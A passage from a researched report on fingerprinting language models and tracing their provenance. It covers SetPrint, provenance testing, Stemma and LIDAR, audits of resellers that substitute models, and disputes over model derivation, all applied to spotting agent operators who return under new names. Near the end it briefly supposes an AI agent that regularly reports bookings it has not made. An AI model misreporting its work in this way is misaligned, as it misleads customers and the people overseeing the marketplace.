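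The best method that uses only behaviour misses 60% of the related models at this strict setting. LLMmap scores far below the 95% it achieved at naming the model behind a chat application. It learned to tell versions apart, which probably prepares it poorly for recognising one model across many alterations.

An observer with access to the inside of a model can do better than REEF's 63%. *SELF* (2025), which builds its fingerprint from the weights, found 97.9% of related models on LeaFBench at the same 1% setting, and a version of HuRef found 88.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table, since they cover 65 models instead of 149. The number is probably smaller because a new system prompt doesn't create new weights.

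SetPrint is the best of the methods that need neither inside access nor a trained classifier, and it works by misspelling questions. Han and colleagues cut four programming exercises to their first 20 words and made four misspelt versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. They collected ten answers to every version, 200 per model, and used an existing language tool to turn the answers into lists of numbers. For each misspelling they then drew an arrow from the average answer to the correct question to the average answer to the misspelt one, and scaled every arrow to length 1. The score for two models is

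score = average of (r − r̄) · (s − s̄)

Here r and s are the two models' arrows for the same misspelling, and r̄ and s̄ are each model's average over all 16.

Subtracting each model's average shift removes the effect that misspellings have on answers in general. Suppose two misspellings shift model A's answers by (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and model B's by (0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of the two models' shifts is 0.28 for each misspelling, which suggests some resemblance. After subtracting the average, which is (0.8, 0) for both models, the dot product is −0.36, because A and B react to each misspelling in opposite ways. When Han and colleagues paired the shifts at random, the AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.494, no better than guessing.

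These scores combine results across all the changes in LeaFBench, so a method that works well under a new system prompt but badly after merging could get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

### Provenance testing and its control models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ask whether one model, g, descends from another, f. They give both models the same short, random prompts and measure how often the first token of the answer is identical:

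μ = prompts with the same first token / all prompts

No fixed threshold for μ can reliably identify descendants, because heavy fine-tuning lowers μ and unrelated models sometimes agree. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure how often g agrees with control models, which are similar but independently trained. They conclude that g descends from f only if g agrees with f significantly more often than with every control.

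Each comparison is a z-test, which measures a gap against the size of gap that chance would produce. In its standard form,

z = (μ − μc) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

where μc is g's agreement with the control, m is the average of μ and μc, and T is the number of prompts. Suppose g agrees with f on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. Then z is about 4.7, far too large for luck. If g agreed with f on only 32%, z would be about 1.0, and a gap of that size could easily be luck.

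With 10,000 prompts, however, the same gap between 32% and 30% gives a z of about 3.1, which would normally count as significant. The gap is real, but it may not come from descent, since two models that learned from similar text can also agree a little more than usual. Nikolić and colleagues tighten their threshold to allow for the number of controls, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. That limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, so unrelated models that really do behave alike can still cause false alarms.

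They tested this on two collections of models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One had ten pre-trained models of one to four billion weights and 100 descendants. The other had 57 pre-trained models of under a billion weights and 383 descendants. The tester had to pick the parent from all the pre-trained models in the collection:

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
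|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more descendants but also produces more false matches. With 3,000 prompts, recall reached 89% and 82%. Recall can't rise much further, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% and 89% of cases.

The controls matter at least as much as the number of prompts. With four randomly chosen controls instead of the full set, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for medicine and coding. Two unrelated coding models look like close relatives when the only controls are general-purpose models. If Marlow's model specialised in travel bookings, the marketplace would need other travel models as controls.

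Precision was close to 100% when the tester had one suspected parent instead of a whole list. The marketplace would be in that position if it knew which model Marlow ran on. But precision also depends on how common descendants are. They made up 383 of the 531 models in the second collection. In a marketplace where few newcomers run on a descendant of Marlow's model, a larger share of the matches would be false.

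### Stemma and inherited mistakes

Scholars identify the medieval manuscript a scribe copied from by looking for inherited variants, such as the same odd reading in two copies. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to language models, using wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as the variants. The method shares only its name with Krishna and Jain's STEMMA, which hid questions about identity in stories and puzzles.

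To build a fingerprint of a source model, Stemma does the following:

1. Take 3,000 questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects, and put each to the source with its four options in four different orders.
2. Keep the questions on which the source picks the same wrong option more than half the time and, on average, rates it at least as likely as any other option.
3. Drop any question on which an unrelated model (Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini) picks that wrong option at least half the time.
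4. Rank the rest, favouring answers that the source holds firmly and the unrelated model seldom gives, and keep the top 40.

The suspect then answers the 40 questions in all four orders, and its score is

A = answers that match the source's wrong option / 160

Wrong answers are better evidence of descent than right ones because good models tend to get the same questions right. Zhang, Safronov and Martin illustrate this with Qwen2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, its instruction-tuned descendant chose the same answer as Qwen2.5-7B 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so 21 times. On the 40 selected questions, the descendant agreed 39 times but Qwen3-1.7B only ten times, as expected from guessing among four options.

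The main test used 56 published models in seven groups. Each group had a pre-trained model, its instruction-tuned version and six further variants, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and, in all but one group, distilled models. It compared the 14 pre-trained and instruction-tuned models with every other model, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Three of the groups were Qwen models with similar designs but separate origins, so a method couldn't succeed just by recognising the Qwen line.

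Stemma's AUC was 0.967. It found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%) at a threshold that wrongly accepted at most 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs. That is at most six pairs, so chance has a large effect on the threshold. Zhang, Safronov and Martin also chose the threshold after seeing the scores, whereas the marketplace would have to choose it in advance.

The older methods did far worse. The main reason seems to be the chat template, the standard text that software wraps around a user's message before a chat model reads it. Pre-trained models usually take plain text. In the main test, each model received questions in its usual format, so a pre-trained source and its chat descendant saw different inputs. In a second test, every model received plain text. The table shows the share of related pairs found at the 1% setting:

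| Method | Usual formats | Plain text for every model |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Provenance testing | 19.4% | 81.6% |
| ZeroPrint | 19.4% | 13.3% |
| LLMmap | 10.2% | 4.1% |

With plain text, provenance testing had an AUC of 0.988, higher than Stemma's 0.965, although Stemma found more of the related pairs. With the usual formats, provenance testing's AUC fell to 0.556. Zhang, Safronov and Martin used only the match rate μ, without the control models. The controls might have helped, because a chat template that lowers a suspect's agreement with its parent should also lower its agreement with the controls. The marketplace could never send Tern plain text, though, because Tern's harness always adds something to it.

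Choosing the questions carefully accounts for much of Stemma's success. With random questions, it found only 14.3% of the related pairs. Using only questions the source got wrong raised this to 43.9%, removing unstable and common mistakes raised it to 67.4%, and the final ranking raised it to 87.8%.

Stemma can test a suspect model through an ordinary chat window, but choosing the questions requires the source model's probabilities for each option. If Marlow ran on a closed model, the marketplace would need the developer's help to get them. Tern would also have to answer exam questions. If it were restricted to discussing flights, it would refuse, and Stemma would count each refusal as a mismatch, making Tern look unrelated to Marlow.

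Another gap is that all 14 source models were original releases. If Marlow already ran on a fine-tuned copy and Tern on a different copy of the same original, the marketplace would be comparing two descendants. Stemma might well detect a resemblance, but Zhang, Safronov and Martin didn't measure how often it would.

### Which changes make a model harder to recognise

Most of these studies report a single figure for many kinds of change. The results that can be separated are these:

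| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| New system prompt, added documents, reasoning instructions or sampling settings | Stemma found 93.5% of related pairs at the 1% setting |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B's descendant kept 39 of 40 selected answers in Stemma's illustration |
| Fine-tuning and other customisation of small models | Provenance testing found 82% to 89% of descendants with 3,000 prompts |
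| Merging in a very small share of a model | *SELF* missed a known case, even with the weights |
| Quantisation | Only pooled results |
| Distillation | Only pooled results |

The first row comes from a separate test in which Zhang, Safronov and Martin did not change the weights. They ran the seven instruction-tuned models with 11 other set-ups, ranging from "You are a helpful assistant" to an instruction to imitate Stephen Hawking. Changing the set-up evidently does little to hide a model's mistakes. However, none of the instructions restricted the model to a particular job, as a flight agent's instructions would.

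The merged model in the table is dot-v2.7, which contains some of TinyLlama's weights. *SELF* attributes its method's failure to detect this link to the tiny share of weights that came from TinyLlama, and the other methods it tested failed too. It isn't obvious that this should count as an error, because if only 2% of a model came from TinyLlama, calling it a descendant would be true but not very informative.

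Quantisation is probably among the easier changes to see through, because it aims to keep the model's behaviour the same.

Stemma's totals don't show how well it detects distillation. Its benchmark has six distilled models, each related to two sources, so these models account for 12 related pairs. Stemma missed 12 related pairs in all, so judging by the total alone, it could have missed every distilled model and nothing else. The results for pre-trained sources alone make that less likely. Stemma missed only four of those 49 related pairs, so it must have found at least two of the six distilled models, though at a slightly different threshold.

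### When a match points to the teacher

Distillation also makes it harder to define a correct match. Five of the six distilled models in Stemma's benchmark have names that mention distillation, and one of those five is Mistral-7B trained on the output of a DeepSeek model. Its weights descend from Mistral-7B, but some of its habits probably come from DeepSeek. Zhang, Safronov and Martin count it as a relative of Mistral-7B because they group models by their base model.

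A comparison of weights should show that a distilled student is a different model from its teacher, but a comparison of answers could match the two. That match would be useful to a developer looking for competitors who trained on its outputs, but it would be a false acceptance for the marketplace. Suppose an honest firm with no connection to Marlow trains a small, cheap model on answers from the model that Marlow runs on, and uses it to rebook flights. The firm's agent may share some of the habits that the marketplace recorded for Marlow.

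Stemma's benchmark can't be used to measure how often this would happen, because none of the teachers named in the distilled models' titles is among its 14 sources. Measuring it would require student-teacher pairs in which the two models have different bases, and controls that learned from similar text but not from that teacher. The controls seem important because Nikolić and colleagues found that independently trained specialised models can resemble each other closely when they do the same job.

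False matches can also be deliberate. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, 2026) and Zhang, Li and Wang (*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, 2026) found that one model's output can pass for another's under some tests.

People often suspect distillation when a model gives another model's name. In July 2026, Berczi and Kim reported that GLM and Kimi models, from two Chinese developers, called themselves Claude. This could happen without any copying of Claude's weights if the developers trained their models on Claude's answers, on public text that contains many conversations with Claude, or, perhaps unknowingly, on a dataset that somebody else had built from Claude's answers.

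A model calling itself Claude can be weak evidence that its developers deliberately trained it on Claude's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 models were deliberately trained this way, and that 80% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90 sometimes call themselves Claude. Then 26 models would use the name, and only 8 of them, about 31%, would have been deliberately trained on Claude's answers.

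Shared mistakes of the kind Stemma tests for would be better evidence than a name, but selecting them requires Claude's probabilities for each answer, which outsiders don't have. Even a strong match would not show whether the developers collected Claude's answers themselves or picked them up with other text. That would require their training records.

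## Observations from deployed services and renamed models

Researchers have tried several fingerprints on services that sell access to a named model. These services pose Marlow's problem in reverse, because the name stays the same while the model behind it may change. In a laboratory test the researcher knows which model gave each answer, but here only the seller does, so an observer who finds a mismatch has to work out what caused it.

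The results matter to the marketplace because many operators rent the models their agents run on. If the rented model changes, an honest agent's fingerprint changes too and may no longer match the one the marketplace recorded at registration.

### Llama models from nine suppliers

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, counting each model from each company as one endpoint. Llama's weights are public, so the researchers could run genuine copies and compare their answers with each endpoint's. They used Model Equality Testing, which measures how different two sets of answers are. For each test they collected 250 continuations of Wikipedia passages, and they also tested the smaller models on coding and chat prompts. They repeated every test ten times and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repeats found a difference.

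Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. The tests used a 1% significance level, so chance alone should have produced less than one failure. All four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's failed, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and says that no supplier saw the research before publication.

A failed test shows that a service's answers differ from the original model's, but not that the supplier swapped the model. The supplier may instead have stored the weights at lower precision, added a watermark or handled the sampling settings wrongly. The output of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's continuations also looked less varied than the original's, which a change in sampling could cause.

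In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to hosted copies of two open-weight models with random sampling switched off, and ran the same models themselves. The hosted models' answers never exactly matched those from their own copies. The researchers attribute this to small variations in how graphics chips calculate and to differences between the suppliers' software, so an honest supplier can fail a sensitive test.

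The test can also miss real changes. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, it typically detected an altered model 77% of the time with 250 answers. Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantised copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy. Classifiers trained on the models' text couldn't tell quantised copies from originals. The figure of 11 in 31 may therefore be too low, but Cai and colleagues did not survey the market, so they give no alternative figure.

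### Resellers of closed models

Some companies resell access to closed models such as GPT-5, often to customers in countries where the developer doesn't sell. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. They identified 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited three of them between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints.

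The main test was LLMmap, which names the closest model on its list. It correctly identified all eight models when the researchers bought them from the developers. On the resellers' endpoints it named a different model in 11 of 24 cases:

| Sold as | LLMmap's match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
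| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |

Only the last four endpoints matched another developer's model. In the first two rows, the matched model is larger and more expensive than the one the customer paid for, and a dishonest provider would be unlikely to make that substitution. LLMmap is known to confuse closely related models, which seems a likelier explanation for those two matches.

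The two GPT-5 endpoints that LLMmap matched to GLM-4-9B were probably not running that model. GLM-4-9B is a small open-weight model, yet the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, on the same problems, it scored 3%. LLMmap's distances suggest that GLM-4-9B was just the least bad match on the list. The endpoints were 20.9 and 23.5 away from GLM-4-9B's reference, while the real GPT-5 was 13.1 away from its own. Model Equality Testing also showed that both endpoints differed from GPT-5, so something had changed.

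LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% when bought from Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the right model but reduced its reasoning before answering, which would save money. Eleven of the 17 services the researchers identified run on related open-source software, so a shared setting could be another cause.

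To estimate the error rates, they built six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine ones in 3% of tests and missed the substitutes in 5%. At a 3% false alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should have failed by mistake. But the genuine endpoints covered only three models and apparently served them without the extra instructions or altered settings that a reseller may add, so the false alarm rate among resellers could be much higher. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which proposes a newer test, notes that methods based on a distance threshold also provide no p-value for an audit.

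### Twenty relays, tested twice

In the newest audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to someone else's model. Ten of the relays charged less than the models' developers, and the other ten charged the same or more.

Their test builds on *KBF* (2026), which identifies a model by facts at the edge of its knowledge. In that study's own trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money and wrongly rejected none of the 16 genuine endpoints. With so few genuine endpoints, the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 17%.

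For each of the two models, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that the genuine model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They put each question to the relay and to the developer's own service five times, then compared the shares of correct answers. In mixtures they made themselves, the test always detected Claude Haiku 4.5 when it supplied a quarter of the answers. It detected GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-6 Astra only 4% of the time when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, and 78% of the time when Luna supplied half.

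They flagged 14 of the 36 combinations of relay and model that they could test. These came from seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the others. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive at best. Some of the gaps were large. One relay's Opus 5 gave 41% correct answers, while the genuine model gave 100%.

Hidden instructions could also lower a relay's score, so Wu and colleagues don't claim that these relays swapped the model. Their billing data makes hidden instructions a serious possibility. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developer's service did for identical requests, as they might if they had added a long system prompt, although relays can also miscount tokens. All five were among the six relays flagged in both rounds of testing. In an early trial, Opus 5's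 score rose from 6 out of 40 to 20 out of 40 after Wu and colleagues removed an instruction about refusing. But extra text doesn't always lower the score, since one relay's Astra had thousands of extra tokens in the second round and answered as well as the original.

Token counts may help show which relays share a supplier. For one question that used 36 tokens at OpenAI, two relays reported 4,416 tokens and a third reported 4,418. All three listed 4,224 of those tokens as cached, meaning stored from earlier requests. The three relays may well buy from one upstream supplier, although Wu and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. If these relays do share a supplier, agents run by unrelated operators could have the same hidden prompt, written by none of those operators, and a recogniser might mistake them for the same agent.

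Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations. Seven gained or lost a flag. Some of these had moved only slightly around the threshold, but in five of the 35, the gap from the genuine model changed by more than 15 percentage points. One relay that charged the full price for Astra had passed easily in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. Part of its traffic may have gone to an older model.

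An agent that relied on such a relay could look like a different agent within three weeks, even if its operator had changed nothing and was unaware of the difference. The marketplace would need to renew its records regularly, and if a new agent didn't match Marlow's record, that would be poor evidence that the two had different operators.

The three audits found mismatches at similar rates:

| Audit | Tested | Failed | What counted as a failure |
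|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31 endpoints from nine suppliers | 11 (35%) | Answers distributed differently from the original's |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 24 endpoints from three resellers | 11 (46%) | LLMmap names another model |
| Wu and colleagues, first round | 36 endpoints from 20 relays | 14 (39%) | Different share of correct answers |
| Wu and colleagues, second round | 35 of the same endpoints | 11 (31%) | Different share of correct answers |

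The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the tests detect different things and none of the samples is random. Zhang and colleagues chose popular resellers that covered all the models, and Wu and colleagues chose relays with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal. None of the percentages estimates how often sellers cheat.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

A known model released under a new name more closely resembles Marlow's return as Tern. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users noticed references to Kimi and asked the company to explain. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a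 quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

A leftover label exposed the connection between Composer 2 and Kimi, and an admission confirmed it. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot staff also found that Composer 2 divided text into tokens exactly as Kimi does. BestHub is a weak source, and it wrongly calls Robinson a co-founder. Even if its account is right, the match would support the connection without proving it, because unrelated models can share a vocabulary.

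The dispute was mainly about credit. BestHub says Kimi's licence requires commercial products above a certain size to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Cursor replied that it complied through a partner company. Moonshot's official account later congratulated Cursor and confirmed that its model was built on Kimi. The successor, Composer 2.5, also builds on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

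Robinson's three-quarters figure is a share of computation, and doesn't measure how recognisable Kimi still is in Composer 2. BestHub describes Cursor's training as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that worked. Much of the computation goes into the attempts rather than into changing the model, so three-quarters of the computation needn't mean three-quarters of the model is new.

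### Pangu Pro and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. On 4 July an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that the model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. zhangxinyue (2025) reports in TMTPost that the paper used the distributions of the models' attention weights as a fingerprint and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two.

Pangu has 72 billion weights and this Qwen model has 14 billion, so their weights can't be compared one by one. Comparing the distributions of the weights avoids that problem, but unrelated models can also score high on such a measure, so the 0.927 means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison.

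HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named the Qwen team. The notice was good evidence that Huawei had reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can reuse code and still train its own weights. On 5 July, Huawei's laboratory denied having continued the training of another company's model, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the laboratory also said it had followed the relevant standards when using open-source code.

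Somebody then deleted the analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy. An unnamed author made the accusation and the accused denied it, and the reports from that week don't establish who was right.

### Solar Open and GLM

The dispute over Solar Open 100B also began with a comparison of weights, but it ended within days. Upstage, a South Korean company, had developed the model in a government-supported project to build national AI models. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, who heads the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that it derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' normalisation weights. The charge was serious because, as Digital Today reports, the government was about to announce the first evaluation of the project's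 five teams.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied that his company had trained the model from scratch and that the similarity was a statistical illusion. Asia Business Daily reports that the weights in question made up about 0.0004% of the model, or about 400,000 out of 100 billion. A few hundred thousand copied weights would still be very good evidence of copying, so their small number isn't a strong defence. His statistical objection is much stronger, because normalisation weights can be this similar in unrelated models.

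In *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI later agreed that weights of this kind can inflate the similarity. The company gives the original similarity as 0.99 and says this figure has to be judged against those for other pairs of models.

This case also involved a side dispute about code. Upstage had used parts of an open-source codebase to make its model easier to run, and it corrected the licence notice. The science minister thanked both chief executives, and a presidential adviser praised a "clean resolution" after two days.

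### Anonymous test models

Developers sometimes hide the names of their own models. In spring 2024 a model called im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. Many users guessed that it came from OpenAI. On 13 May, when OpenAI announced GPT-4o, OpenAI researcher William Fedus wrote that the company had been testing a version of GPT-4o under that name. OpenAI had always intended to claim the model, so observers could confirm their guess by waiting for the announcement.

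### What settled each case

| Model | Alleged or actual source | First evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | References to Kimi | Cursor and Moonshot confirmed it |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen-2.5 14B | Similar attention weights | Huawei denied it; still open in the July 2025 reports |
| Solar Open 100B | GLM-4.5-Air | Similar normalisation weights | Upstage denied it; the accuser revised its analysis |
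| im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot | GPT-4o | Users' guesses | OpenAI confirmed it |

Fingerprints prompted two of the four cases but did not settle any of them. Both confirmed identifications rest on statements by the companies involved, which already knew the answer. Marlow's operator would have no reason to make such a statement.

Better fingerprints might have helped more in the two disputes over weights. Both accusations relied on a similarity score, and people disagreed about how high that score would be for unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues' second independence test would avoid that disagreement, because it gives a p-value even for models with different designs. All four models had published weights, so anyone with enough computing power could have run the test.

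Four cases are too few to show how often fingerprints succeed in practice, and these four are an unusual sample because they became news after somebody noticed a resemblance or a company made an announcement. The sample leaves out any renaming that nobody noticed and any case that two companies settled privately after comparing weights.

These cases are also not whitewashing, because Kimi, Qwen and GLM had no bad record to escape. The disputes were about credit, licences and whether a company had done its own work.

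### Agents that return after misconduct

These audits and disputes, and the research on agent registries and scammers, document no case of an AI agent misbehaving, losing its standing and returning to a market under a new name. Xiong and colleagues counted registrations and suspicious reviews, but not operators who had dropped a bad name. White and colleagues linked conversations with suspected scammers, but treated two conversations as a true match only if both already had the same identity. This work therefore can't show how common whitewashing by AI agents is, or how often anyone has caught it.

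Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow API services, and that four of the 17 had closed by the time they wrote. An operator could reopen under a new name and web address with the same software, and customers would struggle to recognise the operator because so many rival services use that software too. The account of the closures doesn't cover what happened next, so the operators may have returned, moved to another business or given up.

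A lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that whitewashing is rare, because an operator who succeeds at it looks like a newcomer. Measuring it requires a way to identify operators that doesn't depend on the fingerprints. A marketplace that pays its agents' operators through verified bank accounts could use those accounts to count how many delisted operators had registered again, though it would miss any who used someone else's account. It could then test a recogniser on messages from those operators' old and new agents, mixed with messages from honest newcomers, without giving it the bank details. This would measure how often the recogniser links an agent to the wrong operator.

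## Whether recognising a model can stop whitewashing

Nobody has measured how often a recogniser links a newcomer to the wrong operator, but the marketplace can already estimate how much it would gain from knowing which model each newcomer runs.

A fingerprint works best against whitewashing when it comes from a part of the agent that is hard to change and that few honest agents share. Most parts have only one of these qualities. The base model can be hard to replace, because the operator has to find another that does the job as well, but hundreds of honest agents may run the same one. The system prompt, the choice of tools and the stored notes may be unique to Marlow, but the operator can rewrite or delete them in an afternoon.

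A more accurate test won't remove this difficulty, because, like LLMmap and FLIPS, it must either ignore the system prompt or respond to it.

### Private weights and long memories

Some agents do have a part that is both rare and expensive to replace. Suppose Marlow's operator had paid $50,000 to fine-tune an open-weight model on airline rules and kept the result private. Abandoning the model would mean losing that investment, and an honest newcomer would have identical weights only if the operator had sold or leaked them. If the marketplace could compare the two agents' weights, an exact match would almost certainly mean that the newcomer was Marlow under a new name.

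The marketplace will usually have only a chat window, though, and the tests that work best after fine-tuning mostly identify the open-weight parent, which many honest agents may share. The operator could also avoid an exact match by training the model a little more, which changes the file but keeps the skill. The marketplace would need a test that can show that Tern is closer to Marlow than to the parent's other descendants. Stemma, the test based on inherited mistakes, might do this, but its developers tried it only with original releases as the source.

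The operator can, however, keep an agent's memory when the name changes. An agent that has served the same travellers for two years has stored their passport details, seat preferences and unfinished refunds. If Tern uses those records openly, Marlow's old customers will notice. The marketplace could also have a test customer tell each agent a different invented detail, such as an allergy. If Tern later mentioned the allergy told only to Marlow, it would almost certainly have Marlow's records, though Tern could belong to a different operator who had bought them.

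The operator can prevent this by starting Tern with an empty memory, but then Tern loses the use of the old records. Those records are of very little use to an agent that rebooks one flight each for thousands of strangers. A personal assistant may need them a great deal, but its customers would have to follow it to the new name, so it could hardly hide the change from them. Private weights and long memories therefore reduce the general difficulty for some agents, but probably not for the cheap, interchangeable ones that can most easily discard a name.

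### An estimate for 1,000 newcomers

The numbers of agents in the following example are invented, but the error rates come from LIDAR, the test by Wang and colleagues that identifies a model from how it handles coding tasks.

The marketplace keeps a register of the models behind agents it has sanctioned. Of 1,000 newcomers, 20 are returning offenders that still run their old models. The other 980 are honest agents, of which 98 run listed models and 882 run unlisted ones. In the OpenCode harness, LIDAR accepted and correctly named 75.8% of samples from listed models, and wrongly accepted 15% of samples from unlisted ones.

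| Newcomers | Number | Flagged at LIDAR's rates | Flagged by a perfect identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning offenders | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Honest, on a registered model | 98 | 74 | 98 |
| Honest, on another model | 882 | 132 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 222 | 118 |

The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. At LIDAR's rates, only 15 of the 222 flagged newcomers, or 7%, are offenders. With a perfect identifier, the share is 20 out of 118, or 17%. It removes the 132 mistaken matches but flags all 98 honest agents that run a registered model, because those matches are correct.

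This assumes that the register lists only the models of sanctioned agents, and that LIDAR's rates would carry over from coding agents to flight agents. The second assumption is generous, because LIDAR works only with a known harness and the full log. The 222 is also a minimum, because the 75.8% leaves out any cases where LIDAR mistakes one listed model for another. If all the remaining samples from listed models were such mistakes, the total would be about 250.

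A stricter version of LIDAR, with 58.75% correct acceptance and 2.5% false acceptance, would flag about 91 newcomers, 12 of them offenders. Offenders would make up 13% of those flagged, fairly close to the perfect identifier's 17%, but eight offenders would be missed.

The result depends heavily on how many honest newcomers share a registered model. With a perfect identifier:

| Honest newcomers on a registered model | Flagged in all | Share who are offenders |
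|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 95% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 98 | 118 | 17% |
| 327 | 347 | 6% |
| 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

The top row shows the case of private weights. The marketplace would tend to move down the table over time, because each sanctioned agent can add another model to the register. Once the register includes every popular model, nearly every newcomer will match an entry, and a match will carry almost no information.

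Comparing writing style too could shorten the list. With 50 pairs of conversations, White and colleagues' linker found 76% of true matches and wrongly linked 7.3% of agents on the same model. If the marketplace applied it to the 118 newcomers flagged by the perfect identifier, comparing each with one past offender, about 22 would remain, 15 of them offenders. But those rates are for agents that kept their system prompt. If rewriting the prompt left an offender's style no closer to its old one than any other agent's on that model, the linker would flag about nine newcomers, only one or two of them offenders.

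### What to do with a match

Even weak evidence can reduce the number of investigations the marketplace needs to find each offender. It would need about 50 if it investigated newcomers at random, about 15 with LIDAR's flags, and about six with a perfect identifier.

Closer checks suit this kind of evidence because they test for misconduct and don't depend on who the operator is. The marketplace could place test orders with flagged newcomers, ask airlines to confirm a sample of their booking changes, or hold each fee until the airline has confirmed the new booking. An honest agent flagged by mistake would pass by doing its job, with some delay.

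A larger deposit also limits the harm from a mistake, because an honest operator gets the money back. Suppose the marketplace holds $2,000 from each flagged newcomer for six months. If they could otherwise earn 5% a year on it, each loses $50, or about $10,000 in total for the 207 honest newcomers flagged at LIDAR's rates. Small operators who can't raise $2,000 would lose much more, so the marketplace might let them accept slower payment of their fees instead.

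Human review can help if the reviewer looks for other kinds of evidence, such as a shared payment account, a company address or a script reused word for word. A second model fingerprint adds little, because it will probably match the same honest agents, which run the same model. The reviewer should also tell the operator why the agent was investigated and accept evidence in reply. An honest operator whose agent runs the same model as Marlow can't refute the match, but it may be able to show who owns the business and when it started.

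This evidence doesn't justify automatic exclusion. At LIDAR's rates, it would exclude about 14 honest newcomers for every offender. Even with a perfect identifier, a tenth of all honest newcomers would be excluded because of what someone else had done with the same model. The rule would also become less effective once people knew about it, because offenders have the strongest reason to switch models. If half of them switched, a perfect identifier would flag ten offenders and still flag all 98 honest agents.

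A marketplace can reasonably refuse a model when the model itself caused the misconduct, for example by regularly reporting bookings it hasn't made. The marketplace could announce the problem and give operators time to change models. Refusing the model protects customers from a faulty product, but it doesn't stop a dishonest operator from returning.

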